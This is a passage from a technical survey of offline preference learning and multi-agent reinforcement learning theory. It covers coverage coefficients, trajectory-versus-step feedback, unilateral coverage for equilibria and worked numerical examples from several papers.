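The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues used another summarisation model, with 770 million parameters, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. With DPO's logistic loss, the model improved for about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss, it improved at a similar rate and stayed stable. By the end, the average log-ratio was 73 under DPO and 4.7 under the squared loss, and the curvature was 0.00066 under DPO and 2 under the squared loss. At equal excess loss and coverage, the difference in curvature alone makes the bound for DPO about 55 times looser than the bound for the squared loss.

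These measurements support the theory more directly than the win rates do, because they include two quantities from the bound, but they omit coverage and come from only one task. The squared loss also corresponds to a model in which the chance of preferring an answer rises linearly with the reward difference. Agarwal and colleagues consider this model less realistic than Bradley–Terry, and realizability is therefore more likely to fail.

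The 100-step run on Qwen3-1.7B may have been too short to show a collapse of this kind.

### Choosing what people compare

If developers can still collect human judgements, they can do so on the answers the maximising policy produces. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses a form of DPO that collects comparisons of the current policy's answers in every round. Offline DPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/η² to reach a parameter error of η, while the number of rounds the on-policy version needs grows only with log(1/η).

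In medicine, a developer may be able to question experts but not try out new treatments. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method for such cases called Sim-OPRL. It starts from recorded treatment histories without rewards and fits a model of how one situation leads to the next. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Find the policies that would be optimal under some plausible reward, using a pessimistic version of the transition model.
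2. Among them, find the two policies whose outcomes would be hardest to rank with the present data.
3. Simulate a course of events under each policy, ask an expert which is better, and refit the reward.

The method chooses the final policy using pessimistic estimates of both the transitions and the reward. When deciding which comparisons to collect, it uses optimistic estimates of the reward, because a policy that might be best is worth collecting comparisons on.

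If the experts compare recorded histories instead, the regret is at most

transition error + 2ακ × C_R × √(c × log(𝒩/δ)/M)

Here M is the number of comparisons, κ is the factor for the flatness of the logistic curve, and C_R measures how well the recorded histories cover the best policy for learning the reward. The factor α is 1 for histories chosen at random and at most 1 for those whose ranking is most uncertain. C_R can be very large when people compare whole histories. With simulated histories, the second term becomes

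2κ × √(c × log(𝒩/δ)/M)

The reward coverage factor disappears because the comparisons cover the policies that the learner might still choose. The transition error keeps its own coverage coefficient, since experts cannot tell from judgement alone what an untried treatment would do. A one-step problem has no transitions to learn, so new comparisons could remove the whole coverage problem.

An inaccurate transition model also increases the number of comparisons needed to reach a target regret. This number grows as 1/(target regret − transition error)². With a transition error of 0.05, reducing the target regret from 0.15 to 0.10 takes four times as many comparisons.

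In a simulation of patients with sepsis, Pace and colleagues counted the comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. Sim-OPRL needed about 225, choosing the most uncertain pairs of recorded histories took about 642, and a method that could try its policies in the real environment needed 75. In the smallest test problem, the three methods needed 4, 30 and 4 comparisons, respectively. Simulated histories were almost as useful as real ones where the environment was simple, but much less useful for the patients, whose responses are harder to model.

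## When the labels compare whole trajectories

People who give feedback often judge a whole trajectory τ, the full sequence of situations and actions in one episode, for example by choosing the better of two treatment histories. Their choice does not show which of the H steps made the difference. With such labels, the data may have to cover the target policy's whole trajectories, which is much harder than covering its individual steps.

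### Covering steps and covering trajectories

Each requirement has its own coefficient:

C_step = max over h, s and a of P_target(s,a at step h) / P_data(s,a at step h)

C_traj = max over τ of P_target(τ) / P_data(τ)

C_step is never larger than C_traj, because the probability of a step is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through it. C_step can also be far smaller. Suppose the single agent in the running example acts H times in the same situation. In the data it plays action 1 with probability 1/C at each step, independently of the other steps, and the target policy always plays action 1. The density ratio is C at every step, so C_step = C. The target's only trajectory has probability (1/C)ᴴ in the data, so C_traj = Cᴴ. With C = 2, C_step is 2 for any H, but C_traj is 1,024 for 10 steps and 1,048,576 for 20. The density ratio grows in the same way when N agents act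 at once.

### A coefficient for reward differences

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues let r*(τ) be any function of the trajectory, which includes a sum of step rewards as a special case. For a candidate reward r, write u(τ) = r*(τ) − r(τ) for the amount by which r underestimates a trajectory. Their coefficient is

C_pref = max over r in R of (E_target[u] − E_ref[u]) / √(E_data[(u(τ⁰) − u(τ¹))²])

or zero if no ratio is positive. The pair τ⁰, τ¹ is a recorded comparison, and "ref" is a reference policy that the analyst chooses. The numerator measures how far r underestimates the target relative to the reference. Overestimates don't count, because the method is pessimistic.

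If the reference policy generated one side of the comparisons, C_pref is at most √C_traj. It can be much smaller if the class R is restricted. In the running example with C = 2, suppose the same behaviour policy generates both sides and also serves as the reference:

| Steps H | C_traj | C_pref², any function of τ | C_pref², sums of step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 511.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,287.5 | 10 |

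For sums of step rewards, C_pref² is H(C − 1)/2, so it grows in proportion to H instead of exponentially.

The algorithm, FREEHAND, applies pessimism to reward differences. It first keeps every reward in R whose likelihood is close to the maximum. It then chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the reference policy across these rewards.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy π̂ satisfies

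J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ C_pref × κ × √(c × log(𝒩/δ) / M)

for a comparator π, where κ and 𝒩 are the logistic factor and the bracketing number from before. If the comparator is the reference policy itself, C_pref is zero, so π̂ is at least as good as the reference. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues therefore recommend using the policy behind the data as the reference.

The second step is computationally hard in general. The paper suggests replacing the limit on the likelihood with a penalty and alternating gradient steps between the policy and the reward, but it does not test this version.

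The bound assumes that the learner knows how one situation leads to the next. If the learner doesn't, the algorithm also keeps a set of plausible transition models, and the bound gains a second term. The coverage factor in that term depends only on individual steps, even if the reward depends on the whole trajectory. Unknown dynamics therefore add to the error but are not the reason trajectory coverage is needed.

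### When covering the steps is not enough

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues also prove that a small C_step does not always make learning possible. In the simplest version of their example, the agent acts twice in the same situation. Either action 1 pays 1 at each step and action 0 pays nothing, or the reverse is true. The data contain only two trajectories:

| Trajectory | Share of data | Total if action 1 pays | Total if action 0 pays |
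|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| 1, then 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| 1, then 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, then 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each action makes up half the data at each step, so C_step is 2 for the best policy under either reward. But every recorded trajectory has a total of 1 under both rewards, so no amount of this data can distinguish them. Any policy's regrets under the two rewards add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. If the data included the reward of each step, one episode would be enough to tell which reward is the true one.

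This example depends on how the data were collected. The second action is always the opposite of the first, even though the situation is the same. A Markov policy, which chooses using only the current situation and the step number, cannot produce this pattern. If the two actions were independent, a quarter of the trajectories would be "1, then 1", and the learner could compare them with the others. The difficulty does not come from the dynamics, which are trivial, or from the use of preferences, since numerical scores for whole trajectories would be just as uninformative. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues conclude that trajectory feedback is intrinsically harder than step feedback unless further assumptions hold, for example about the structure of the reward, but the rewards in this example are already sums of step rewards.

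Pooling records can produce data of this kind. Suppose one clinic always treats patients on the first day and another always on the second. If the earlier treatment cannot be inferred from the recorded symptoms, the pooled data have this form, even though each clinic follows a Markov policy. Adding the previous action to the description of the situation makes the pooled behaviour Markov, but then the data never contain action 1 after action 1, so C_step becomes infinite.

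Another of their theorems shows that regret can be as large as a constant times √(C_traj/M). The data in its main example contain one trajectory with action 1 at every step and one with the other action at every step, so C_step equals C_traj. The theorem therefore confirms that poor coverage can increase regret, but it doesn't show that M must grow as Cᴴ to keep regret fixed when C_step stays at C.

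### Recovering step rewards from totals

For Markov behaviour policies, the answer is more favourable. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study data in which each trajectory has one score, the sum of its step rewards. Their method converts the scores into step rewards:

1. Split the data into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the function in R whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded scores, by least squares.
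3. Fill in the predicted step rewards on the second half, and run any offline learning algorithm that needs them.

If R contains r* and totals lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ c × H^(3/2) × √(C_step(π) × log(|R|/δ) / M)

The recovered numbers are pseudo-rewards, which may not be close to the true reward of each step. For example, adding 0.3 to every reward at step 1 and subtracting 0.3 from every reward at step 2 leaves every trajectory's total unchanged, so the shift can't be detected from the labels. The shift is harmless because it also leaves every policy's expected total unchanged.

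The danger is that errors cancel in the data and not under the target policy. Jia and colleagues show that a Markov behaviour policy prevents this. Given the situation at step h, what happened earlier is independent of what happens later. If the accumulated error before step h varied a lot between trajectories passing through that situation, the later errors could not reliably cancel it, and some totals would be visibly wrong. In any situation that the data visit often, the errors before and after it must therefore be nearly constant. The target policy visits the remaining situations at most C_step times as often as the data do. Linking the steps together gives

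E_target[e(τ)²] ≤ c × H³ × C_step × E_data[e(τ)²]

where e(τ) is the error in a trajectory's total. In the two-clinic example, the second action depends on the first, so the errors can cancel exactly.

The improvement is large for long episodes, but the constant in the proof, c = 7,425, matters for short ones. With C_step = 2 and C_traj = 2ᴴ, the new factor is smaller than C_traj only for episodes of at least 29 steps.

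This conversion requires uniform coverage, as do other methods that optimise a fixed r̂ without pessimism. To avoid this requirement, Jia and colleagues adapt ARMOR, an existing model-based method, to trajectory scores. The adapted method evaluates each policy with its own pessimistic model, so the data need to cover only the steps of the best policy, rather than its trajectories as in FREEHAND's general guarantee.

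None of this helps much with a chatbot that writes one token at a time. Its situation is the whole text so far, so the behaviour policy is Markov, but the last situation and action together contain the entire trajectory, so C_step is as large as C_traj. Jia and colleagues expect the benefit in problems such as robotics, where the current situation does not include the whole past.

Developers who can generate new continuations can also label a step by restarting from it many times and averaging the outcomes. This average estimates the action's Q-value, the expected reward from that step onwards. Jia and colleagues prove that using Q-values as step rewards can select a policy that loses at least a third of a unit of reward, even if the values are exact. Adding up Q-values counts a late reward again at every earlier step. Subtracting the average value of the situation from the Q-value gives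 the advantage, which avoids this repeated counting and preserves the best policy.

### Additive rewards and other outcomes

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how much step labels are worth when the behaviour policy is Markov. Their algorithm, OPAC, alternates between two operations. It finds step rewards and a value function that fit the data but are unfavourable to the current policy, and then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values. If each step reward lies between 0 and 1 and the function classes are rich enough, its regret is at most of order

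H² × √(C_step(π*) / M)

apart from logarithmic factors, where π* is the best policy. This again requires only single-policy coverage of steps. On the same reward scale, the bound for the simple conversion grows as H^(5/2).

Ren and Xie also construct problems with two actions, one situation per step and C_step of at most 2 in which every algorithm has a regret of order H²/√M, where H is the number of steps and M the number of trajectories. M must therefore grow as H⁴/(accuracy)², compared with a known lower bound of H³/(accuracy)² when every step has its own label. With 20 steps, the difference is a factor of 20, ignoring constants. This lower bound covers only values of C_step up to 2, although Ren and Xie describe their result as tight in C_step too.

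The number of trajectories needed can again grow exponentially with the number of steps if the outcome is not a sum. Suppose an episode succeeds only if every step succeeds, each step has one right action out of two, and the actions in the data were chosen at random. Only one trajectory in 2ᴴ succeeds, and the failures give almost no information about which step went wrong. For outcomes like this, Ren and Xie prove that getting expected regret below 1/8 can require more than 2ᴴ⁻² trajectories, which is 256 for 10 steps and 262,144 for 20. The dynamics in their examples are deterministic and C_step is at most 2. If every step were labeled, one episode would be enough to identify all the right actions.

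Some outcomes that are not sums remain learnable. Ren and Xie consider known rules that combine step rewards one step at a time, and measure the loss of information with two coefficients. The reward process coefficient is

max over r ≠ r′ of Σ_h E_data[(r_h − r′_h)²] / E_data[(R(τ;r) − R(τ;r′))²]

where R(τ;r) is the outcome that the step rewards r produce. It is large when very different step rewards lead to nearly the same outcomes. In the all-or-nothing example it is H × 2ᴴ⁻¹, or 5,120 for 10 steps. The Bellman inverse coefficient replaces the outcomes in the denominator with the targets used to compute value functions. If both coefficients are moderate and the rule meets some regularity conditions, the number of trajectories needed grows only polynomially with H.

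These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, moving 0.3 of reward from step 2 to step 1 doesn't change any outcome, so the reward process coefficient is infinite if R contains both reward functions. OPAC's guarantee for sums still holds because it requires accurate totals but not accurate step rewards.

### Preferences instead of scores

The data must cover the same trajectories or steps whether the labels are preferences or scores. When a trajectory's reward is the sum of its step rewards and the behaviour policy is Markov, Jia and colleagues bound the error in the reward difference between two policies by the same H^(3/2) × √C_step term as for scores, multiplied by V × e^(2V). Here V is the range of a trajectory's total reward. Ren and Xie's H² × √C_step rate also holds for preferences, up to constants that depend on the choice model.

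These factors again result from a wide reward range. If each of ten steps can add 1 to the total reward, V is 10 and e^(2V) is about 485 million, so the bound can grow exponentially with H even when the steps are well covered. This doesn't happen if the total reward stays bounded as episodes become longer, but then each step has less influence on the choice.

People can instead compare two actions in the same situation, assuming the best possible actions afterwards. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues show that the logistic factor then depends on the range of the advantage, which can be much smaller than the range of the total reward. The data must cover the situations and actions of the best policy, and every action must appear among the alternatives they are compared with. The guarantee also assumes that the best action is seldom only slightly better than the others. If the gap is always clear,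 the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error. The method requires people to judge the long-term consequences of a single action, which may be harder than comparing two finished episodes.

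## Distributions produced by other agents: why covering the equilibrium is not enough

To check whether a joint strategy is an equilibrium, a learner has to predict the rewards when a single agent deviates from it, as well as the rewards when no one does. Data from an equilibrium may contain no such deviations, and then no learning method can tell whether the joint strategy is an equilibrium.

### Three coverage conditions

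Let π* be a Nash equilibrium. Cui and Du (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*, measure coverage by the largest density ratio over all joint policies that differ from π* in at most one agent's behaviour:

C_uni(π*) = max over agents i and policies μ of C_max(μ, π*₋ᵢ)

They call this the unilateral coefficient, and the data have unilateral coverage if the coefficient is finite. Single-policy coverage requires a finite ratio only for π* itself, and uniform coverage requires one for every joint policy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues define the same three conditions for linear rewards, using the length of feature vectors instead of density ratios.

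Take a game in which one agent chooses a1 or a2, the other chooses b1 or b2, and the equilibrium is (a1,b1). Three datasets show how the conditions differ:

| Combinations in the data, equally common | Single-policy | Unilateral | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a1,b1), (a2,b2) | 2 | ∞ | ∞ |
| (a1,b1), (a2,b1), (a1,b2) | 3 | 3 | ∞ |
| all four | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Unilateral coverage does not require (a2,b2), because both agents would have to deviate to reach it.

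### Two games that produce the same data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough, adapting a construction from another paper by Cui and Du. One agent, the receiver, gets the reward and chooses b1 or b2. The other, the payer, loses the same amount and chooses a1 or a2. The data contain two of the four combinations:

| Combination | Share of data | Reward in game 1 | Reward in game 2 |
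|---|---|---|---|
| (a1,b1) | ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (a2,b2) | ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (a2,b1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (a1,b2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In game 1, b1 gives the receiver 0.5 more than b2 whatever the payer does, and a1 costs the payer 0.5 less than a2 whatever the receiver does. The only equilibrium is therefore (a1,b1). In game 2 both rankings are reversed, so the only equilibrium is (a2,b2). Each equilibrium makes up half of the data, so the single-policy coefficient is 2 in both games.

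But every recorded reward is 0.5. If people compare the outcomes instead of scoring them, each outcome wins half the time. No one can tell the two games apart using either kind of data, however much is collected.

Suppose the learner recommends that the receiver play b1 with probability p. In game 1 the receiver could gain 0.5(1 − p) by always playing b1, and in game 2 it could gain 0.5p by always playing b2. These gains add up to 0.5, so the equilibrium gap is at least 0.25 in one of the games. A learner that has both agents choose at random has a gap of exactly 0.25 in both games. A learner that picks a recorded combination has a gap of 0.5 if it picks the wrong one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues add up the gains of all agents instead of taking the largest, so their lower bound is 0.5.

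The limit of 0.25 still holds when the aim is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In both games, the reward is the sum of one part that depends on the payer's action and another that depends on the receiver's, so an agent's potential gain depends only on how often it plays each action, not on how its actions are correlated with the other agent's.

Telling the learner that the rewards are additive would not help either, because the data show only the combined effect of a1 and b1, not the effect of either one alone. The medical records in which every patient got both drugs or neither have the same defect.

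### Why one agent does not have this problem

With one agent, suppose two possible rewards agree on every recorded action, and the data contain the best action under each. Then the recorded action with the highest reward is best under both, so the learner can choose it without knowing the rewards of unrecorded actions. That is why single-policy coverage is enough for a pessimistic learner.

In a game, which recorded combination is an equilibrium depends on the unrecorded rewards. (a1,b1) is an equilibrium only if the payer pays the receiver at most 0.5 at (a1,b2) and at least 0.5 at (a2,b1). If the learner scored these deviations pessimistically, it would underestimate what each agent could gain by deviating, and both recorded combinations would look like equilibria.

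The exception is a game in which all agents share one reward. The joint policy with the highest reward is an equilibrium, because no agent can raise the reward by changing its policy. The learner can treat the team as a single agent that chooses joint actions, so if it uses pessimism, the data need to cover only the best joint policy.

### Why unilateral coverage is enough

Cui and Du combine pessimism with optimism, which they believe no earlier offline algorithm had used. Write J_low,i(π) for the lowest expected reward of agent i that the data leave plausible under the joint policy π, and J_high,i(π) for the highest. The learner looks for the policy that minimises

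S(π) = max over agents i and policies μ of [J_high,i(μ, π₋ᵢ) − J_low,i(π)]

This is an optimistic estimate of what an agent could get by deviating, minus a pessimistic estimate of what it gets now. Cui and Du sum this difference over the agents, but taking the maximum matches the definition of the equilibrium gap used so far.

If the true rewards are among the plausible ones, S(π) is never smaller than the true gap of π. The guarantee then follows in three steps:

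1. The chosen policy π̂ minimises S, so its gap is at most S(π̂), which is at most S(π*).
2. No agent can gain by deviating from π* under the true rewards, so S(π*) contains nothing but estimation errors.
3. These are errors on π* and on its unilateral deviations, all of which the data cover.

In a one-step game, the chi-squared transfer limits each error to √(C_uni(π*) × ε′), where ε′ again bounds the training error of every plausible reward. This gives

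gap(π̂) ≤ 2√(C_uni(π*) × ε′)

For the dataset with three combinations and ε′ = 0.0001, the gap in game 1 is at most 0.035, and the learner does not need to know the reward for (a2,b2). For the dataset with two combinations, S is at least 0.5 for every policy, because each unrecorded reward could be anything from 0 to 1.

An equilibrium may require agents to randomise over many combinations of actions, so Cui and Du calculate one margin of error for the whole policy instead of one for each combination. Suppose a policy mixes 100 combinations equally and each has 100 records. Separate margins would be of order 1/√100 = 0.1, and their average would also be 0.1. A single margin for the policy's average reward, based on all 10,000 records, would be about 1/√10,000 = 0.01.

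Zhang, Wang and colleagues extend this method to comparisons, using all reward parameters close to the maximum-likelihood estimate as the plausible set. They correctly conclude that unilateral coverage is sufficient, but their printed bound has two defects. One is that it does not shrink to zero if the features can represent a constant reward, because the constant cannot be determined from comparisons. In the two-game example, the length that measures coverage of (a1,b1) stays near 0.71 however many comparisons there are. For one-step games, subtracting a reference vector from all features fixes this, because adding a constant to an agent's rewards does not change what it gains by deviating.

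The bound also lacks the factor κ, which accounts for the flatness of the logistic curve. Its derivation uses a lemma from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, but with the regularisation constant λ where the original has the slope γ. With κ restored, the bound grows exponentially with the range of the total reward, as other bounds for comparisons do.

### The cost of computing the policy

The learner can evaluate S efficiently for any one policy, but finding the policy that minimises S may require checking every candidate. For example, if ten agents each choose between two actions in a single situation, with probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, product policies.

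A fast method for all games is unlikely to exist. Computing even an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard when the rewards are fully known, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient algorithm. Two-player zero-sum games, in which one agent gains what the other loses, are easier. Cui and Du's algorithm for these games finds each agent's policy separately, by gradient steps on its worst-case reward, and the number of steps grows as the inverse square of the optimisation error.

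### Experiments with simulated preferences

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a simpler algorithm because the one in their theorem is too slow. It fits a reward model to comparisons, fits a second model to imitate the recorded behaviour, and trains the agents on the learned reward plus β times the log-probability of each action under the imitation model. The log-probability term makes the algorithm pessimistic by penalising actions that are rare in the data.

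The experiments used four tasks. In Spread, each agent must reach a different landmark without colliding. In Tag, a team of predators chases prey controlled by a fixed policy. In Reference, each of two agents must reach a landmark that only its partner knows. In Overcooked, two cooks gather ingredients, prepare dishes and serve them. Each dataset had 38,400 trajectories (960 for Overcooked) and ten times as many pairs. A Bradley–Terry model applied to the true returns simulated the human choice within each pair.

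The trajectories came from four kinds of team: fully trained experts, teams of experts with one partly trained member ("unilateral"), teams of partly trained agents ("rookies"), and agents acting at random. Average returns for three of the tasks were:

| Dataset | Expert : unilateral : rookie : random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.16 | −18.89 | 238.89 |
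| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.03 | −18.80 | 221.80 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −20.98 | −18.80 | 35.26 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.01 | −28.97 | 3.36 |

The evidence for unilateral data comes from Overcooked. When a quarter of the trajectories came from teams with one weaker member instead of expert teams, the return rose from 35 to 222. Results for Mix-Expert varied widely, with a reported margin of ±55, but a second algorithm, MABCQ, showed the same pattern, with returns of 239, 215, 50 and 1. A third, MAIQL, scored 17 with the most diverse data and zero with the rest.

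The other tasks give less support. In Reference, adding random trajectories to the expert data was enough, and adding unilateral ones brought no further improvement. In Spread, the differences were smaller than the margins of error. In Tag, which requires precise movement, the share of expert trajectories mattered more than diversity.

The experiments also don't test the theorem directly, because all four tasks are cooperative and the scores are returns, not equilibrium gaps. When agents share a reward, data that cover the best joint policy are enough in principle. Copying the experts would presumably have scored well in Overcooked, so the return of 3.36 is a failure of the training method, whereas in the two-game example every method fails.

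A likely cause is that comparisons between equally good expert episodes contain little information about the reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured the squared error between standardised predicted and true rewards, where unrelated predictions score 2. In Reference, the error was 2.33 with expert data and between 1.09 and 1.19 with the other datasets.

This explanation does not fit Overcooked, where the most diverse data gave a higher error than expert data (2.04 versus 1.72) but also a much higher return (239 versus 3). Step-by-step accuracy may be the wrong measure there. Rewarding a cook for preparing a dish gives nearly the same total as rewarding it for serving the dish, yet the two reward functions differ by 2 on the same error scale.

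Diverse data were not enough without pessimism. In Overcooked, agents trained on the Diversified dataset scored zero when β was 0 or 0.1, and 240 when it was 100. The method also did worse with more agents. In Spread with seven agents, it scored −25.5 per agent with Mix-Unilateral data, worse than a random policy, which scored −23.6.

### When fewer deviations are enough

Zhang, Bai and Jiang show that some games can be learned without covering every deviation. They replace the density ratio with the class-relative ratio. Their bound trades off how well the data cover each deviation against how close that deviation comes to being a best response. The resulting condition is never stricter than unilateral coverage and equals it in the worst case.

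For example, suppose each agent receives 0.95 at the equilibrium and rewards cannot exceed 1. An agent could then gain at most 0.05 by deviating. So once the equilibrium's value is known, S is at most 0.05, even if the data contain no deviations and the unilateral coefficient is infinite.

The relevant deviations also depend on the type of equilibrium. The paper covers Nash, coarse correlated and correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, an agent sees its recommended action before deciding whether to replace it, so the data have to cover what happens when one agent replaces its recommendation and the others follow theirs.

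Minimising S can still miss an equilibrium that can be identified from the data. Take the dataset with three combinations and suppose game 2 is the true one. The unrecorded combination, (a2,b2), is an equilibrium for any reward x between 0 and 1, because the receiver would get 0 by switching to b1 and the payer would pay 1 by switching to a1. But S uses x = 1 to estimate what the receiver could get and x = 0 to estimate what it gets now. S is therefore 1 at (a2,b2), so the learner chooses (a1,b1), where S and the true gap are both 0.5. Using the same plausible reward in both estimates would avoid this mistake.

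### Checking coverage without knowing the equilibrium

Chen and Zhang (2026) object in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* that unilateral coverage is circular, because you have to know the equilibrium to check whether the data are sufficient to find it. For example, the unilateral coefficient of the three-combination dataset is 3 in game 1 and infinite in game 2.

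This is a practical difficulty and does not invalidate the theorem, since Cui and Du's algorithm never uses the coefficient. The minimised value S(π̂) also gives the learner an upper bound on the gap without knowing π*. For the three-combination dataset, S(π̂) is 0 in game 1 and 0.5 in game 2, so the learner would know whether it had succeeded. However, this check depends on realizability, is available only after the algorithm has run, and may be impractical to compute for a large neural network.

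Chen and Zhang instead use a condition from *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*. It replaces π* with a reference policy that the learner knows, and requires the data to cover every joint policy that differs from the reference in only one agent's behaviour. If the reference policy generated the data, the coefficient is one divided by the smallest probability that any agent gives to an action. It is 2 when each agent chooses between two actions with equal probability.

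To keep the solution close to the reference, each agent maximises its reward minus a KL penalty with weight 1/η. The learner fits the rewards by least squares and computes a Nash equilibrium of the penalised game, with no pessimistic estimates. Apart from logarithmic factors, the gap in the penalised game is at most of order

N × η × C_ref × exp(ηN) × log(|R|/δ) / M

where C_ref is the coefficient for the reference policy. The limit shrinks as 1/M, whereas the limit from minimising S shrinks as 1/√M. The improvement comes from a cancellation. Each agent's learned policy is its exact best response under the learned rewards, so the first-order error in its current value cancels the first-order error in its best response. Only squared errors remain. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves the same 1/M rate for two-player zero-sum games with a KL penalty, assuming unilateral coverage.

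The exponential factor arises because rewards between 0 and 1 let each agent change the probability of an action by a factor of up to exp(η), and the changes of N agents multiply. *Fast Rates* counts only the other agents, so its factor is exp(η(N − 1)). A small η keeps the factor small but moves the solution away from an equilibrium of the original game.

Game 1 shows the size of this trade-off. If the reference policy chooses at random, the penalised equilibrium has a gap of 0.5/(1 + exp(η/2)) in the original game. Reducing the gap to 0.1 requires η of about 2.8, which makes the factor exp(2η) 256. Reducing it to 0.01 requires η of about 7.8, which makes the factor about 5.8 million. A user can check the reference-based condition in advance, but the bound may still be useless at the accuracy required.

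Computing the penalised Nash equilibrium can be intractable too. Chen and Zhang also give an iterative algorithm that finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of the penalised game, but its error after T rounds shrinks only as 1/√M + 1/T.

### Human preferences as a game

The same problem arises with a single language model if people's preferences do not come from a reward. Huang and colleagues treat this case as a game between two policies. Each policy answers the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer minus the probability that they prefer the other. A minimax winner is a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time.

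In the earlier example of circular preferences among three answers, a policy that gives each answer a third of the time is a minimax winner, but no single answer is.

Huang and colleagues prove that covering a minimax winner is not enough to find one. They construct two cases in which the minimax winner's single-policy coefficient is at most 2. The gap is the sum of what the two players could each gain by changing policy. For any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected gap is at least 1/8 in one of the cases, even if the algorithm is designed for only these two cases.

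They could not reuse Cui and Du's games, because here both players choose from the same answers and swapping the answers must reverse the payoff. An example with three answers meets this requirement:

| Comparison | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | a wins 50% | a wins 50% |
| a against c | a wins 75% | a never wins |
| b against c | b never wins | b wins 75% |

Suppose the data contain a and b equally often and never contain c. Answer a is a minimax winner in case 1 and b in case 2, so the data cover a winner in either case, with a coefficient of 2. But the comparisons look the same in both cases. Whatever policy the learner chooses, some answer beats it at least 58 per cent of the time in one of the cases.

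Under the Bradley–Terry model this cannot happen, because each answer has its own reward and the answer with the highest reward beats all others. The more general preference model therefore needs better data.

Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm for this setting, an iterative version of χPO. It first learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. It then improves the policy over many rounds, each time maximising the predicted payoff against the current policy minus a chi-squared penalty. For every C ≥ 1, the gap is at most of order

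subopt(C) + C × (V × log(|Π|/δ)/√m + log(|Π||L|/δ)/√M)

Here L is the class of candidate preference functions, M is the number of human comparisons, and m is the number of extra, unlabeled answer pairs that the developer samples from the reference policy. V limits the size of the rewards implied by the candidate policies. The first term, subopt(C), is how much more an unrestricted opponent can gain against the learned policy than an opponent whose chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is at most C.

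Huang and colleagues say that the number of comparisons needed is proportional to C, but the bound contains C/√M, which implies that the number is proportional to C². If answer c made up 1 per cent of the data, a policy that always gives c would have a chi-squared divergence of 99, and the bound would require roughly 10,000 times as many comparisons as for C = 1.

The guarantee still requires a much weaker condition than unilateral coverage. Either player may deviate to any answer, so unilateral coverage would require the data to cover every answer a policy could give. Iterative χPO requires the data to cover only one strong reply to the policy it learns.

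## How the guarantee weakens as agents are added

Unilateral coverage makes the coefficient finite but not necessarily small. In the running example, the coefficient can double with each new agent, and the amount of data needed doubles with it. Whether this happens depends on the rewards, the equilibrium and how the agents behaved in the data.

### An error on a single joint action

In the running example, each of N agents independently plays 1 with probability 1/C in the data, and all of them play 1 in the target. Suppose r̂ is exact on every joint action except "all play 1", where it is off by Δ. That joint action has probability 1/Cᴺ in the data, so ε = Δ²/Cᴺ, and

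squared error on the target = Δ² = Cᴺ × ε

For C = 2, this gives:

| Agents | Cᴺ | Training error needed for a squared error of 0.02 on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00002 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00000002 |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the squared error can never exceed 1. When ε = 0.0001 and there are 14 or more agents, the guarantee's upper bound on this error is at least 1, so it adds no information.

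The growth is slower when the target is closer to the data, but still exponential. If each agent plays 1 three quarters of the time in the target and half the time in the data, the largest density ratio is 1.5ᴺ and the mean squared ratio C₂ is 1.25ᴺ. For 20 agents, these are about 3,325 and 87.

No method can avoid the factor Cᴺ if the reward can be any function of the joint action. The earlier argument about two rewards that the data cannot separate also applies to the joint action "all play 1". With 20 agents and C = 2, the probability that a million records contain no example of it is 0.39. For one of the two rewards, the expected squared error on the target is therefore at least 0.39 × 0.25 ≈ 0.10. Zhan and colleagues also give Cᴺ as the worst case for general games.

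A pessimistic learner can avoid joint actions that are missing from the data, but it may need data on them to find an equilibrium. Suppose agents 2 to N each get a reward of 1 for playing 1 and 0 for playing 0. When they all play 1, one of agent 1's two actions gives it a reward of 1 and the other gives it 0, and the learner has to infer which from the data. If any of them plays 0, agent 1 gets 0.5 whichever action it takes. If every agent in the data plays uniformly at random, agents 2 to N all play 1 in only one record in 2ᴺ⁻¹ on average.

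Without such a record, every joint policy has an equilibrium gap of at least 1/(N + 1) in one of the two cases, or 0.09 for ten agents. If g is the larger of a policy's two gaps, agents 2 to N each play 0 with probability at most g, so they all play 1 with probability at least 1 − (N − 1)g. In one of the cases, agent 1 picks the wrong action at least half the time when the others all play 1, so g ≥ (1 − (N − 1)g)/2, which rearranges to g ≥ 1/(N + 1).

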